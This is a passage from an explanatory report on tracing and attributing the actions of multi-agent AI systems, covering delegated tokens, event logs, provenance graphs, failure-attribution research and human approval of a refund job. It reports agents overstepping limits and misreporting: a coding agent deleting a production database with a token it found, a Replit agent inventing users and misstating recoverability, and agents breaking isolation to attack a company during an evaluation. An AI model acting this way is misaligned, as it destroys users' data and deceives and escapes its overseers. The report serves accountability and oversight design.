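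A related draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across several token formats and to classify what type of entity each actor is. It expires on 1 November 2026, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December, unless newer versions replace them. Neither is a standard yet, so a company building the refund job in late 2026 would have to choose its own conventions for the nested part of the token and make sure that its own services understand them.

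### A token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to one agent in April 2026. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent came across a mismatched credential and decided by itself to fix the problem. It sent Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command that deleted the live database and the backups on the same storage volume in nine seconds.

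According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agent got its authority from a token it found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only for managing website domains, but Railway gave every token full permission for every operation, including deletion. The commentary calls the command "unauthenticated", but by its own description the agent presented a valid token. Railway could recognise the token as genuine but had not limited it to its intended purpose.

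Attribution is almost as hard in this case as it was with the shared login in the refund job. If the log had recorded only the token, investigators would have looked to whoever managed the domain names. PocketOS had only one agent to suspect. If four sub-agents had been working in that environment and all of them could read the file, the provider's record would have been the same whichever one sent the command.

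Crane also asked the agent what had happened, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking. Several news reports called this reply a confession. The model wrote it after the event in answer to a question, so it is weaker evidence than the command and the token, which existed at the time.

A token limited to domain names would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's reasoning. Railway's dashboard already let users reverse a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions sent through its programming interface took effect immediately and users could not undo them. ITPro reports that Railway has now extended the 48-hour period to that interface. The company recovered the data, though Mondaq puts the outage at more than 30 hours. The delay protects against mistakes by any author, known or unknown, but it suits stored data better than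 refunds and emails.

### What hosted event logs hold

Database logs record changes, and agent services separately record what the agents did. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can list a session's past events or filter them by type, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*. The events include the creation of each thread, messages between threads, and every tool call with its result. When a workflow run creates a thread, the creation event includes the run's identifier.

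Tool calls include the outcome of a permission check. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the outcome is "allow", "ask" or "deny", usually with the policy that produced it. If approval is required, the answer arrives as a separate event. The fields Anthropic describes for that event cover the tool call, the decision and an optional explanation for a refusal, but not the name of the person who decided. A company with several approvers therefore needs its own record of who made each decision. Calls to custom tools, which the customer's own application runs, have no permission outcome.

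This record is enough to explain the error in Ms Lind's balance. Sub-agent 3's thread would contain a query at 18:00 that returned $100 and a write of $70 at 18:46. Sub-agent 1's thread would contain a write of $80 in between. But a reader of either thread alone would see an agent doing its job properly, so someone has to suspect a shared account before opening both.

The company can make the search easier by downloading the events and looking for the account number. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer with one lane for each thread, where users can filter, copy or download events. Only people with a Developer or Admin role can open it, so the manager who gave the instruction may have to ask a colleague what happened.

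An event's timestamp records when the service finished processing it, which may differ from when the database accepted the write. The two writes were 16 minutes apart, so their order is not in doubt. If they had come within a second of each other, the database's version numbers would be a more reliable way to order them.

Anthropic advertises that its console shows which agent did what, in what order, and "why". The event log supports the "why" less well than the rest. In its event reference, Anthropic describes the thinking event as a signal that the agent is making progress, without the content of the thinking. The viewer's documentation, however, lists thinking among the things its transcript shows. The viewer may display only the signal, or it may have access to text that the event history leaves out.

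Without that text, an investigator has only the task message, the data the agent received and whatever it wrote in reply. The investigator can use these to explain a stale balance, but not why sub-agent 2 silently skipped a customer if the agent never mentioned that decision in its messages. The log can have other gaps. It records an event when the service condenses an agent's history, after which the agent may no longer have the original figures in its context. It can also contain a placeholder for message content that Anthropic withholds under its model policy.

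Outside tools may record less than the service does. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a tracer for Claude Managed Agents that so far covers only the top level of a session. For the refund job, it could record the orchestrator's actions but miss the sub-agents' calls to the payment service. GitHub's development kit for its Copilot agent puts sub-agents' events in the same stream as the main agent's. Only the sub-agents' events have an agent identifier, so a program that drops this field while copying the log would make every action look like the main agent's.

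### Traces of which call started which

A distributed trace records activity as a tree of spans. Each span records one piece of work, when it started and ended, and which span started it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and exchanging traces, has conventions for generative AI that give common names to facts about model calls, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same data. Coralogix, a monitoring company, gives examples such as "gen_ai.request.model" for the model and "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" for the amount of text it received, and warns that the move from older names to newer ones is still under way.

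OpenAI's *Tracing* includes an example from a recorded session in the Agents API. In one 97-second turn, the main agent started two sub-agents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched documents. They took 24 and 21 seconds and overlapped. The trace has 3 agent spans, 11 spans for model responses and 10 for tool calls, and each model response and tool call appears under the agent that made it. A reader can open a tool span to see the arguments and the result.

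Anthropic's Agent SDK offers something similar to developers who run agents on their own machines. A sub-agent's spans appear under the parent agent's tool call that started it, so a single trace can show the whole delegation chain. This feature is still in beta.

Identifying the manager at the top of the chain takes extra work, because Anthropic's software by default attaches the identity of the credential that called Anthropic. In an application with many users, that credential is the same for everyone. A developer who wants the manager's name in the trace has to add it to each request, and it then appears on every span and event. According to Anthropic's help pages, Cowork, another of its products, tracks the instruction by giving all events that follow from one user prompt a shared identifier.

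A trace can also extend to the programs an agent runs, because the Agent SDK can pass every shell command an identifier for the current position in the trace. If the company's refund program runs as a shell command and stores this identifier with each database write, the investigator can go straight from the row with the wrong balance to the span that produced it. This would supply the run and sub-agent fields with little new code. Some tracing libraries also record each retry in the span, with its attempt number and the error that caused it.

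However, even a perfect trace doesn't link the two sub-agents involved in a lost update. Sub-agents 1 and 3 are separate branches under the orchestrator, and neither started the other, so no line joins them. The timeline shows only that they worked during the same hour, which is true of all four sub-agents.

### Provenance of the data

A provenance graph connects data instead of calls. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for such graphs. In PROV, an entity is a piece of data, an activity uses or generates entities, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, links the prompts and responses of AI agents to the records of the larger workflow.

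The two corrections to Ms Lind's account would look like this:

| Data used | Activity | Data generated |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, version 7 ($100) | Sub-agent 1's correction | Balance, version 8 ($80) |
| Balance, version 7 ($100) | Sub-agent 3's correction | Balance, version 9 ($70) |

Both corrections start from version 7, and nothing uses version 8. In a graph this appears as a fork where there should be a line, and software can search for forks without any information about refunds. If sub-agent 3 quoted the new balance in its email, the graph also links the email to version 9, so the company can find that message when it corrects the account.

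Provenance is useful even when no concurrency control would have helped. In the canary case, agent B copied geo's faulty image about two seconds before agent A repaired it. A check when B wrote would have passed, because the image B had read was still current. But a record that geo-canary came from that image would have let someone find the copy after the repair.

Such a graph is only as accurate as its information about what each agent read. The simplest way to get this information is to ask the agents. Anthropic's debugging advice for Managed Agents includes telling an agent to summarise what it did and found. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) instead puts a server between the agents and their shared records. Each time an agent requests a record, the server logs the record's name and version for that agent. The server uses this log for optimistic control, rejecting a write if another record the agent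 read has changed. In one of Khan's examples, this stops two agents from saving code and tests for the wrong kind of database after a third agent changes the shared description. Khan says the reason for this design is that agents do not have to declare what they read or contain any coordination code.

The log can also expose stale reads without blocking them. Khan switched the rejections off and ran four agents that planned data systems. The server recorded that 590 of 639 writes relied on a version that had since changed. With rejections on, it let none of 638 through. Khan attributes the high rate to the test, in which all four agents wrote at once to records that depended on each other. The test therefore shows that the log detects stale reads, but doesn't measure how common they usually are.

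In a later check of agents' own reports, Khan had an agent list the shared records it used at each step, then had two language models and one person review a sample of 400 step-record pairs. The models' verdicts imply that 32% of the claimed uses were false, and the person's imply 49%. These rates are rough, since the two models agreed only moderately with each other and the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards, working on a single-agent task. Still, a report that lists too many sources is a poor basis for a provenance graph, because it connects a write to data that did not influence it.

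Khan's log has different weaknesses. In a test with four agents, only 26.1% of their references to shared records matched a request in the same step, and the share ranged from 16.4% to 48.9% depending on the kind of task. Much of the rest came from text already in an agent's context. If the server also counts requests from earlier in the session, it covers 99.8% of the references agents reported. Khan cautions that this figure relies on the agents' inflated reports, and puts coverage of the reads that influenced the work below 70%.

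A request also proves only that the server sent the data. Sub-agent 3's query for 50 balances would put 50 entries in its log, but each correction depends on only one of them. Under Khan's rule, if sub-agent 1 changed Ms Lind's account, the server would reject sub-agent 3's next write for any other customer, even though that write didn't depend on her account.

The log also does not establish which agent read the data. Each agent states its own identifier in the request, and Khan assumes that agents cooperate and do not forge requests. Khan plans to have each agent sign its requests with its own secret. A company that combined such a log with delegated tokens could take the agent's name from the token. It would then have both the author of a write and the version it relied on, without asking a model for either.

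### What the records cost

The volume is manageable if the company chooses what to store. Suppose each refund takes five tool calls (look up the charge, send the refund, read the balance, write the balance and send the email), each after a separate model response. The 200 rows then produce about 2,000 spans, which is few for a modern database. Storing the text can take much more space. If every call adds 500 tokens to an agent's context, a sub-agent with 50 customers accumulates 125,000 tokens over its 250 calls. A log that stores each message once stays at that size, but one that saves the model's full input at every call repeats the earlier history and reaches about 15.7 million tokens for one sub-agent.

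Privacy is a reason to store less. By default, the Agent SDK exports tool names and call durations but not the content an agent reads and writes. Anthropic advises developers to keep this default unless they have approved their monitoring system for such data. But a trace without content shows that sub-agent 3 called the balance tool, but not that it wrote $70. The fields proposed for the database log are a reasonable compromise because they are almost all identifiers and version numbers, and the amounts can stay in the billing database, where the company already protects them.

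Delegated tokens can also reveal too much. A payment service outside the company has no obvious need to know the manager's name or how many agents handled the request. Prasad and colleagues let a deployment disclose the full chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. If the payment service sees only the current actor, the company must keep a record of the rest of the chain to be able to trace a disputed refund to the instruction behind it.

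Records can also disappear or change. The Agent SDK sends traces in batches every five seconds by default, and any unsent traces are lost if the process dies. Failed exports produce no error in the application unless the developer turns on diagnostics. Both problems are most likely during a crash or an outage, when sub-agents also leave half-finished batches and ambiguous writes. The billing database's log does not depend on this export, which is another reason to store the identifying fields there.

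Someone with enough access can alter a log on purpose, and an agent can do so by mistake. If the audit table is in the billing database and the shared login can edit it, a sub-agent that tidies up after an error might delete the evidence of it. PocketOS lost its backups because they were on the same volume as the data, and a log stored there would have been lost too. The sub-agents' credentials should therefore allow them, at most, to add entries to the log, and a copy should exist where they cannot reach it.

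Retention in the hosted services depends largely on the company using them. Anthropic keeps a session's history, including the customers' details in it, until someone deletes the session. Only the self-hosted form of Managed Agents qualifies for Anthropic's zero-retention option. OpenAI builds a trace only after a turn ends, and an export includes only the traces that already exist, so the company has to repeat or automate the export to get later ones.

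Apart from any legal duty to keep logs, the refund company needs to store at least enough with each write to identify the sub-agent that made it. A customer may not notice a wrong balance until a statement arrives weeks after the run. If a developer has deleted the session by then to protect customers' data, only the billing database remains, and whether it can identify sub-agent 3 depends on what the company stored with the write at 18:46:20.

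## Finding the component that caused a failure

With the right fields in the billing database, the company can establish that sub-agent 3 wrote the $70 balance. But sub-agent 3 may not have caused the error, because it may have only passed on an earlier wrong value. Failure attribution identifies the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, so that developers can decide what to repair. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes failure attribution as a fast-growing field that no earlier survey had covered systematically.

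Finding the responsible component by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled the causes of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. In many runs several agents had made mistakes, so the experts had to decide which mistake mattered most.

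### The decisive error

A failed run can contain mistakes that do no harm, because a later agent corrects them or never uses the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. If agent i made a mistake at step t, let τ(i,t) be the run that would have followed had the agent acted correctly, with everything before step t unchanged. The mistake is decisive if

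Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

(i*, t*) = arg min t, over all pairs (i, t) that pass the test.

Suppose the orchestrator in the refund job copies a charge number wrongly into its message to sub-agent 2. Sub-agent 2 refunds the wrong charge and then emails the customer the wrong amount. Correcting the email would leave the refund wrong, so the email is not decisive. Correcting either the refund or the orchestrator's message would repair the run. The message was the earlier error, so the orchestrator is the responsible agent.

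The definition is less clear about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions so that they are correct too, while *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, re-simulates them. The difference matters when a run has two unrelated mistakes. Suppose sub-agent 2 refunds a charge it shouldn't, sub-agent 4 later does the same with a different charge, and the run fails if any refund is wrong. If all later actions become correct, correcting sub-agent 2's refund is enough to prevent the failure. If sub-agent 4 acts as before, it repeats its mistake, so correcting either refund alone doesn't prevent the failure, and the run has no decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

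Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent has the job of checking facts, the run is recoverable until the checker misses the error, so they attribute the failure to the checker. Zhang and colleagues' rule would attribute it to the agent that invented the fact. Because the benchmarks use different rules, their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

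### Reading the log

The simplest automated method is to give a language model the log and ask which agent failed and where. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

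The researchers tested the methods on Who&When, their dataset of 184 labelled failures. Of these failures, 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by hand, and 126 come from teams that a program assembled. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations.

When GPT-4o read the logs, the best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. The 53.5% came from reading the whole log at once, probably because the model could compare all the agents, but this method was worse than random guessing, on average, at identifying the step. The 14.2% came from reading the log step by step. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in runs of 93 to 130 steps. The refund job has about 1,000 tool calls.

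An approximate answer is easier to get. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the experts' answer in 43% of cases, which would give a person a short passage to read. Like the experts, all three methods attributed the most failures overall to the agent that browses the web. A developer choosing which agent to improve could use that result, but it would not help the company answer Ms Lind.

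### Replay and trained tracers

A developer can also test a suspected cause by correcting one step and rerunning the steps after it. AgenTracer does this one step at a time, starting with the first. A model that has the right answer to the task proposes a small correction, the system reruns everything after it, and the search stops at the first correction that leads to success. A run of 1,000 steps could therefore need up to 1,000 partial reruns. In the refund job, each rerun would also need a simulated payment service, because the real one would send the money again.

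Replay may also identify a different step each time, because altering one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Who Broke the System?*). Xia, Gao and colleagues instead have one model propose a cause and several others review it, then use the reviews to train the first model. Without this training, neither the first proposal nor the reviewers' vote was accurate enough.

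A tracer is a model trained on failures with known causes to predict the decisive step from the log. The AgenTracer team collected such failures partly by replay and partly by fault injection, in which they corrupted one step of a successful run and, if the run then failed, recorded that step as the cause. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 2,000 examples, and it beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

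*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even lighter tracer. It turns each step into a list of numbers representing the step's meaning and the agent's identity, and a small neural network gives every step an error score. This takes 0.61 seconds per run on the automatically assembled teams, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that relies on a language model's reasoning. The tracer also adjusts each score for the step's position in the run. When sub-agents run in parallel, that position depends partly on which sub-agent was faster, so an adjustment learned from agents taking turns may not carry over.

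### Causal graphs

A log lists steps in order of time, but a step may depend on something that happened fifty steps earlier. Several methods from 2026 therefore rebuild the log as a graph, in which a link from one step to another means that the later step used the earlier one's result. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call their method EMFA. It works as follows:

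1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Link each step to the earlier steps whose information it used.
3. Follow the links backward from the visible failure to collect every step that contributed to it.
4. Go through those steps in order and mark where an error appears, spreads or gets corrected.
5. Separately, look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
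6. Take up to four suspects and ask a model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

Step 6 sounds like replay, but nothing is rerun. The model only judges what would have happened.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which divides the run into subtasks and writes a standard for each. It then searches from subtasks down to agents and steps for the point where the work first fell short of the standard. DCFA links one step to another only if the first came earlier, the second would not have happened without it, and the first was enough to cause the second. A language model judges the last two conditions.

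The table shows how the methods perform on Who&When without the correct answer to the task. The 2026 figures come from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
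| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

It isn't clear which of the two newer methods is better. CHIEF's own paper reports 77.6% and 29.3% on Magentic-One and 76.8% and 52.0% on the automatic teams, and three of these four figures are higher than those in the table. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points for steps on Magentic-One is a difference of two logs out of 58.

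The improvement since 2025 is large, but some of it may not transfer to other work. CHIEF builds its graph using worked solutions from GAIA and AssistantBench, the two question sets that Who&When also draws on. A company with a new refund job has no such solutions. EMFA also follows written rules about responsibility, such as how to separate the fault of an agent that wrote a plan from that of the agent that carried it out. Such rules help most when the people judging the results divide fault in the same way.

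### Complete and partial traces

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that for at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. It records the instructions, messages and other context that went into each step, along with the tool results and the agents' setup.

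Their best method without replay was an agent that could search the trace for itself. The amount of information made a clear difference:

| What the method could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and setup, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, without setup | 57% | 23% |
| Complete trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

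Chen and colleagues report that complete traces improved accuracy by 22% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and by 76% for identifying the step. These are relative increases, and accuracy for steps rose from 17% to 30%. Replay added only three percentage points for steps, or about seven of the 220 runs. In all these results, the method had the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with a complete trace fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

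Inputs matter in a fan-out because the orchestrator controls what information each sub-agent receives. If the orchestrator left out the manager's remark about customers with two subscriptions, the sub-agents' outputs would look normal. Someone would have to compare the manager's conversation with the four messages to the sub-agents to notice the omission.

### When experts disagree about the cause

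*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes that each failure has a single correct step to blame. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 failed runs, explained each choice and described what the agent should have done. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might mark an agent's attempt to solve a problem with code as faulty because they expected it to start with a web search, while another would accept the attempt.

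The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps the experts' disagreement by ranking steps by the share of experts who marked them, so a developer can start with the steps that all of them considered faulty. When the researchers sampled a model's answer several times, the answers together matched the experts' views well. They conclude that results on Who&When were poor mainly because it accepts only one answer. That plausibly explains some of the errors, but a longer list of steps is also more likely to include any particular expert's choice, and a developer with time for one repair still has to choose a step from the list.

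The experts who annotated TraceElephant agreed more often than those who annotated MP-Bench. Before they discussed their answers, their Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The TraceElephant experts had to name one responsible component, while the MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which may explain part of the difference.

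### The assumption that agents take turns

Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, as do AgenTracer, CHIEF, EMFA, StepFinder, Xia and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and MP-Bench. This assumption suits the systems in their datasets, where agents take turns and the log is one sequence. The accuracy figures above therefore don't measure how well these methods work when sub-agents act at the same time.

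The assumption that one agent acts at each step can still hold here, because a database accepts writes to a record one at a time. An investigator can put the reads and writes on Ms Lind's account in a single order, and the lost update will still appear in it. Defining a correction is harder. With these methods, the investigator looks for a step with wrong content and works out what would have happened with the right content. In a lost update, each step has reasonable content given what the agent knew, and only its timing relative to another agent's step needs to change.

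Replay also becomes harder when sub-agents work at the same time. While sub-agent 1 spends 20 seconds working out a balance, the other three are partway through their own tasks, so the log doesn't divide into events before and after the corrected step, as it does when agents take turns. A rerun has to reproduce those overlaps. Otherwise, the error may disappear merely because an agent was faster the second time, and the developer could wrongly credit the correction.

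Causal graphs miss the lost update for another reason. The links back from the wrong balance lead to sub-agent 3's write and then to its early query. They never reach sub-agent 1's correction, because no later step used the correction. A method that follows only existing links therefore finds only sub-agent 3's steps, and the arithmetic in them is correct.

### The lost update and the canary

Neither sub-agent made a mistake with Ms Lind's balance, so under a strict reading of the definition there is no decisive error. If a change in timing also counts as a correction, there are several. Each of the following would have produced the right balance of $50:

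| Change | Who would have to act differently |
|---|---|
| Put both of Ms Lind's rows in the same batch | Orchestrator |
| Read her balance at 18:46 instead of 18:00 | Sub-agent 3 |
| Leave her row until the end of the batch, at 18:49 | Sub-agent 1 |
| Provide a tool that subtracts amounts inside the database | Developer |

The rule then chooses the earliest step, the orchestrator's division of the list. This is useful because sorting the list by account would protect later runs as well. But an expert who considers 50 rows per sub-agent a sensible split might not mark the orchestrator's choice as something to correct, and the rule would then not choose it.

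If the investigator looks only at the sub-agents, the earliest step is sub-agent 3's query at 18:00. If both sub-agents had read the balance within the same few seconds, with sub-agent 1 slightly ahead, the rule would have identified sub-agent 1 instead, even though neither would have behaved any better or worse. The rule can never identify the developer's missing tool, because it isn't a step in the log.

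The canary case, in which agent B copied a faulty image shortly before agent A repaired it, gives a similar result. The failure would have been avoided if B had read the image after the repair, or if A had listed the deployments after B created its copy. The earlier of these two steps is A's first listing. Chen and colleagues' rule might instead point to A's last listing, when A saw the new copy and left it alone, because the run was still recoverable until then. Both rules point to A, but the first suggests changing when the agents run, while the second suggests having A check deployments that appear during its work.

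### Allowing several faulty agents

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, start from a definition that allows more than one culprit. The correct answer for a failed run is a set

{(a₁, S₁, Y₁), (a₂, S₂, Y₂), …},

in which each entry contains a faulty agent, all its faulty steps and the types of error it made. For Ms Lind's balance, such a set could include sub-agent 1 with its write, and sub-agent 3 with its early query and its later write. That describes the failure better than either agent alone, although the word "faulty" still doesn't fit.

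In the experiments, however, Jiang and colleagues split the task in two. The first part is to identify the faulty agents and their types of error, and the second is to identify one responsible agent and one key step. On the second part, ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. The data appear to be TracerTraj, AgenTracer's collection, so the figures are not comparable with those on Who&When. Faults that a program inserts on purpose may also be easier to recognise than those that arise during ordinary work.

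ASCon represents a run as a chain that links each step to the next one in time. In the refund job, 16 minutes would pass between the two writes to Ms Lind's account. The four sub-agents would make about 320 tool calls in that time, nearly all of them about other customers. The chain would link sub-agent 1's write to whichever unrelated call came next.

A list of several agents also doesn't show how their actions combined. Correcting any one action might have prevented the failure, or the others might have caused it anyway.

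### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a measure for this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They ask how many other things would have to change before one agent's action made the difference. If the smallest such number is k, the agent's degree of responsibility for the outcome is

1 / (k + 1).

The degree is 0 if no set of other changes would make the action matter. Chockler and Halpern illustrate degrees of responsibility with an election among eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any supporter could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote could decide the result, so k = 5 and each has degree 1/6.

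Suppose the company owes a customer one refund, but three sub-agents each send it. The outcome to explain is that she was paid more than once. If one sub-agent had not paid, she would still have received two refunds. Its payment makes a difference only if one of the others had also not paid, so k = 1 and each sub-agent has degree 1/2. With n sub-agents, the degree is 1/(n − 1). The decisive-error test with replay finds no decisive error here, because no single correction prevents the overpayment.

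Changing either sub-agent's timing would have been enough to prevent the lost update, so k = 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for both. The same is true of the two agents in the canary case.

A sub-agent's degree of responsibility depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. If the question is why the company paid the customer exactly three refunds instead of two, any one sub-agent could have changed that alone, so each has degree 1. An investigator should choose the description before calculating the degrees.

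The company also can't use the degrees to divide the cost between the suppliers of the two sub-agents, because the degrees aren't shares of a whole. In the lost update, the sub-agents have degree 1 each, which already adds up to 2, and the orchestrator and the developer in the table above also have degree 1. The measure shows that any of these changes would have worked, but not which is cheapest or which the company could reasonably have expected.

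The degree of responsibility also doesn't measure blame, because it does not depend on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose sub-agent 3 had reason to believe there was a 1% chance that another agent would change Ms Lind's balance in the meantime, and that its early query would otherwise do no harm. Its degree of blame for the wrong balance is then 0.01, although its degree of responsibility is 1. The degree of blame covers only what an agent could foresee, and moral and legal blame depend on much more.

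### Counting participants among 1,200 agents

These calculations are manageable for two or three agents whose actions are all in one log. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a much larger group of agents, many of which had attacked an outside company while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. The case shows what investigators can learn about participation when there are too many agents to study one by one. It has no delegation chain like the one in the refund job, because the agents were not sub-agents carrying out one user's instruction.

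In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. That many messages and files leave evidence of which agents worked together, even if no orchestrator kept a list. Investigators could identify the agents that joined without first deciding which of them was decisive.

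METR was more tentative about the agents' purpose. The attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Messages and written reasoning can support such a conclusion but not prove it.

The number of participants also doesn't determine how much any one agent mattered. Suppose any 50 of the 700 participants could have carried out the attack. Then 650 others would have had to stay out before one agent's withdrawal made a difference, so each participant's degree of responsibility would be 1/651. If instead one agent had found a password that all the others needed and no other agent could have found, its degree would be 1. Both cases have 700 participants, so an investigator would have to know what each agent contributed and whether another agent could have done the same.

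## What a person can approve, watch and stop during a run

By the time anyone investigates Ms Lind's balance, the money and the emails have gone out. The manager could have acted earlier by reading a plan before the run, answering requests for permission during it, or stopping it. How much this would have helped depends on what the manager could see at the time and whether software enforced her decision.

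### Consent to an instruction and consent to its effects

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a gap between what people authorise and what agents produce. A person authorises a task in ordinary language, but the system's permissions apply to single operations, such as a command or a database write. The consequences of these operations add up to an outcome that perhaps nobody approved. Huang argues that most oversight works on operations, so a record can contain dozens of approvals without showing what they led to. Huang adds that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify the level at which it should apply.

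Huang gives the example of an entrepreneur who spent days building software with an agent from Replit, a programming service. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him he could not recover the data. Huang attributes this to many plausible steps that nobody challenged. This explanation fits the deletion poorly, because a rule requiring confirmation before any mass deletion would probably have caught it.

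The refund job is a clearer example. Suppose the manager may refund up to $5,000 a month without asking the finance department, and assumes that all 200 rows are monthly subscriptions at about $25, but 20 of them are annual subscriptions at $300. The refunds total 180 × $25 + 20 × $300, or $10,500. The company owes them all, so a person who checked each refund against the customer's charges would approve all 200. If the annual subscriptions are spread evenly through the list, the total passes $5,000 at about the 96th refund, and nothing about that approval request looks unusual.

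| What the manager approves | What she sees | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Her own sentence | The annual subscriptions and Ms Lind's second row |
| The plan | The steps and four batches of 50 rows | The total, and an account that is in two batches |
| Each tool call | One customer and one amount | The total, and what other sub-agents have changed |
| The total effect | 200 charges, 199 accounts, $10,500 | Faults during the run, such as a lost update or a duplicate |

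### Approving a plan

Anthropic suggests that developers tell the agent to describe a workflow run's phases and the number of agents in each, then wait for a go-ahead. It acknowledges that nothing enforces this, because there is no approval step before a run starts.

A company can enforce the wait for a manager's approval by using two sessions. The first has read-only tools and produces the plan. After the manager agrees, the company's software starts the second, which has the refund tool. A single session would be less secure because Anthropic fixes a session's tool settings when it starts, so the session would have to be able to send refunds from the beginning.

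A plan that lists phases and agents doesn't include refund amounts. The manager would learn more from a dry run, in which the agents look up every charge and propose a refund, and an ordinary program adds up the proposals. She would then read "200 charges, 199 accounts, $10,500 in total, largest refund $300". She would know from the total to call the finance department, and from the number of accounts that one customer appears twice. Once she approves the list, the refund tool can reject any charge or amount that isn't on it. According to Huang, users of some programming tools already approve the desired end state before an agent writes any code.

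Huang also cites a stricter rule from Google DeepMind's framework for delegation, under which people should assign a task only if software can verify its outcome. The refunds meet this rule because a program can check that each wrong charge has exactly one refund of the right amount. The emails meet it only in part, because a program can count them but can't easily judge whether they are clear. Being this exact also leaves the agents less to do. After the manager has approved 200 specific refunds, an ordinary program could send them, and the agents' useful work would be finding the charges and dealing with exceptions.

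The wording of an instruction matters more when an agent works unattended than in conversation. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, a developer's account of running several programming agents in one night, points out that a misunderstanding in conversation takes one more message to fix, while an unattended agent settles any ambiguity by itself. The developer had told one agent that a file was "out of scope". After an automatic check rejected the phrase as vague, the developer replaced it with explicit orders not to touch, merge or delete the file. The manager could likewise replace "correct their balances" with "subtract exactly the amount refunded".

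### Approving each tool call

Claude Managed Agents has three permission policies for tools. Under "always allow", a call runs without approval. Under "always ask", it waits until someone allows or denies it. Under "auto", Anthropic's server evaluates the call and either runs it, denies it or asks for approval. These policies apply to the tools that agents use inside a workflow run, but not to starting the run.

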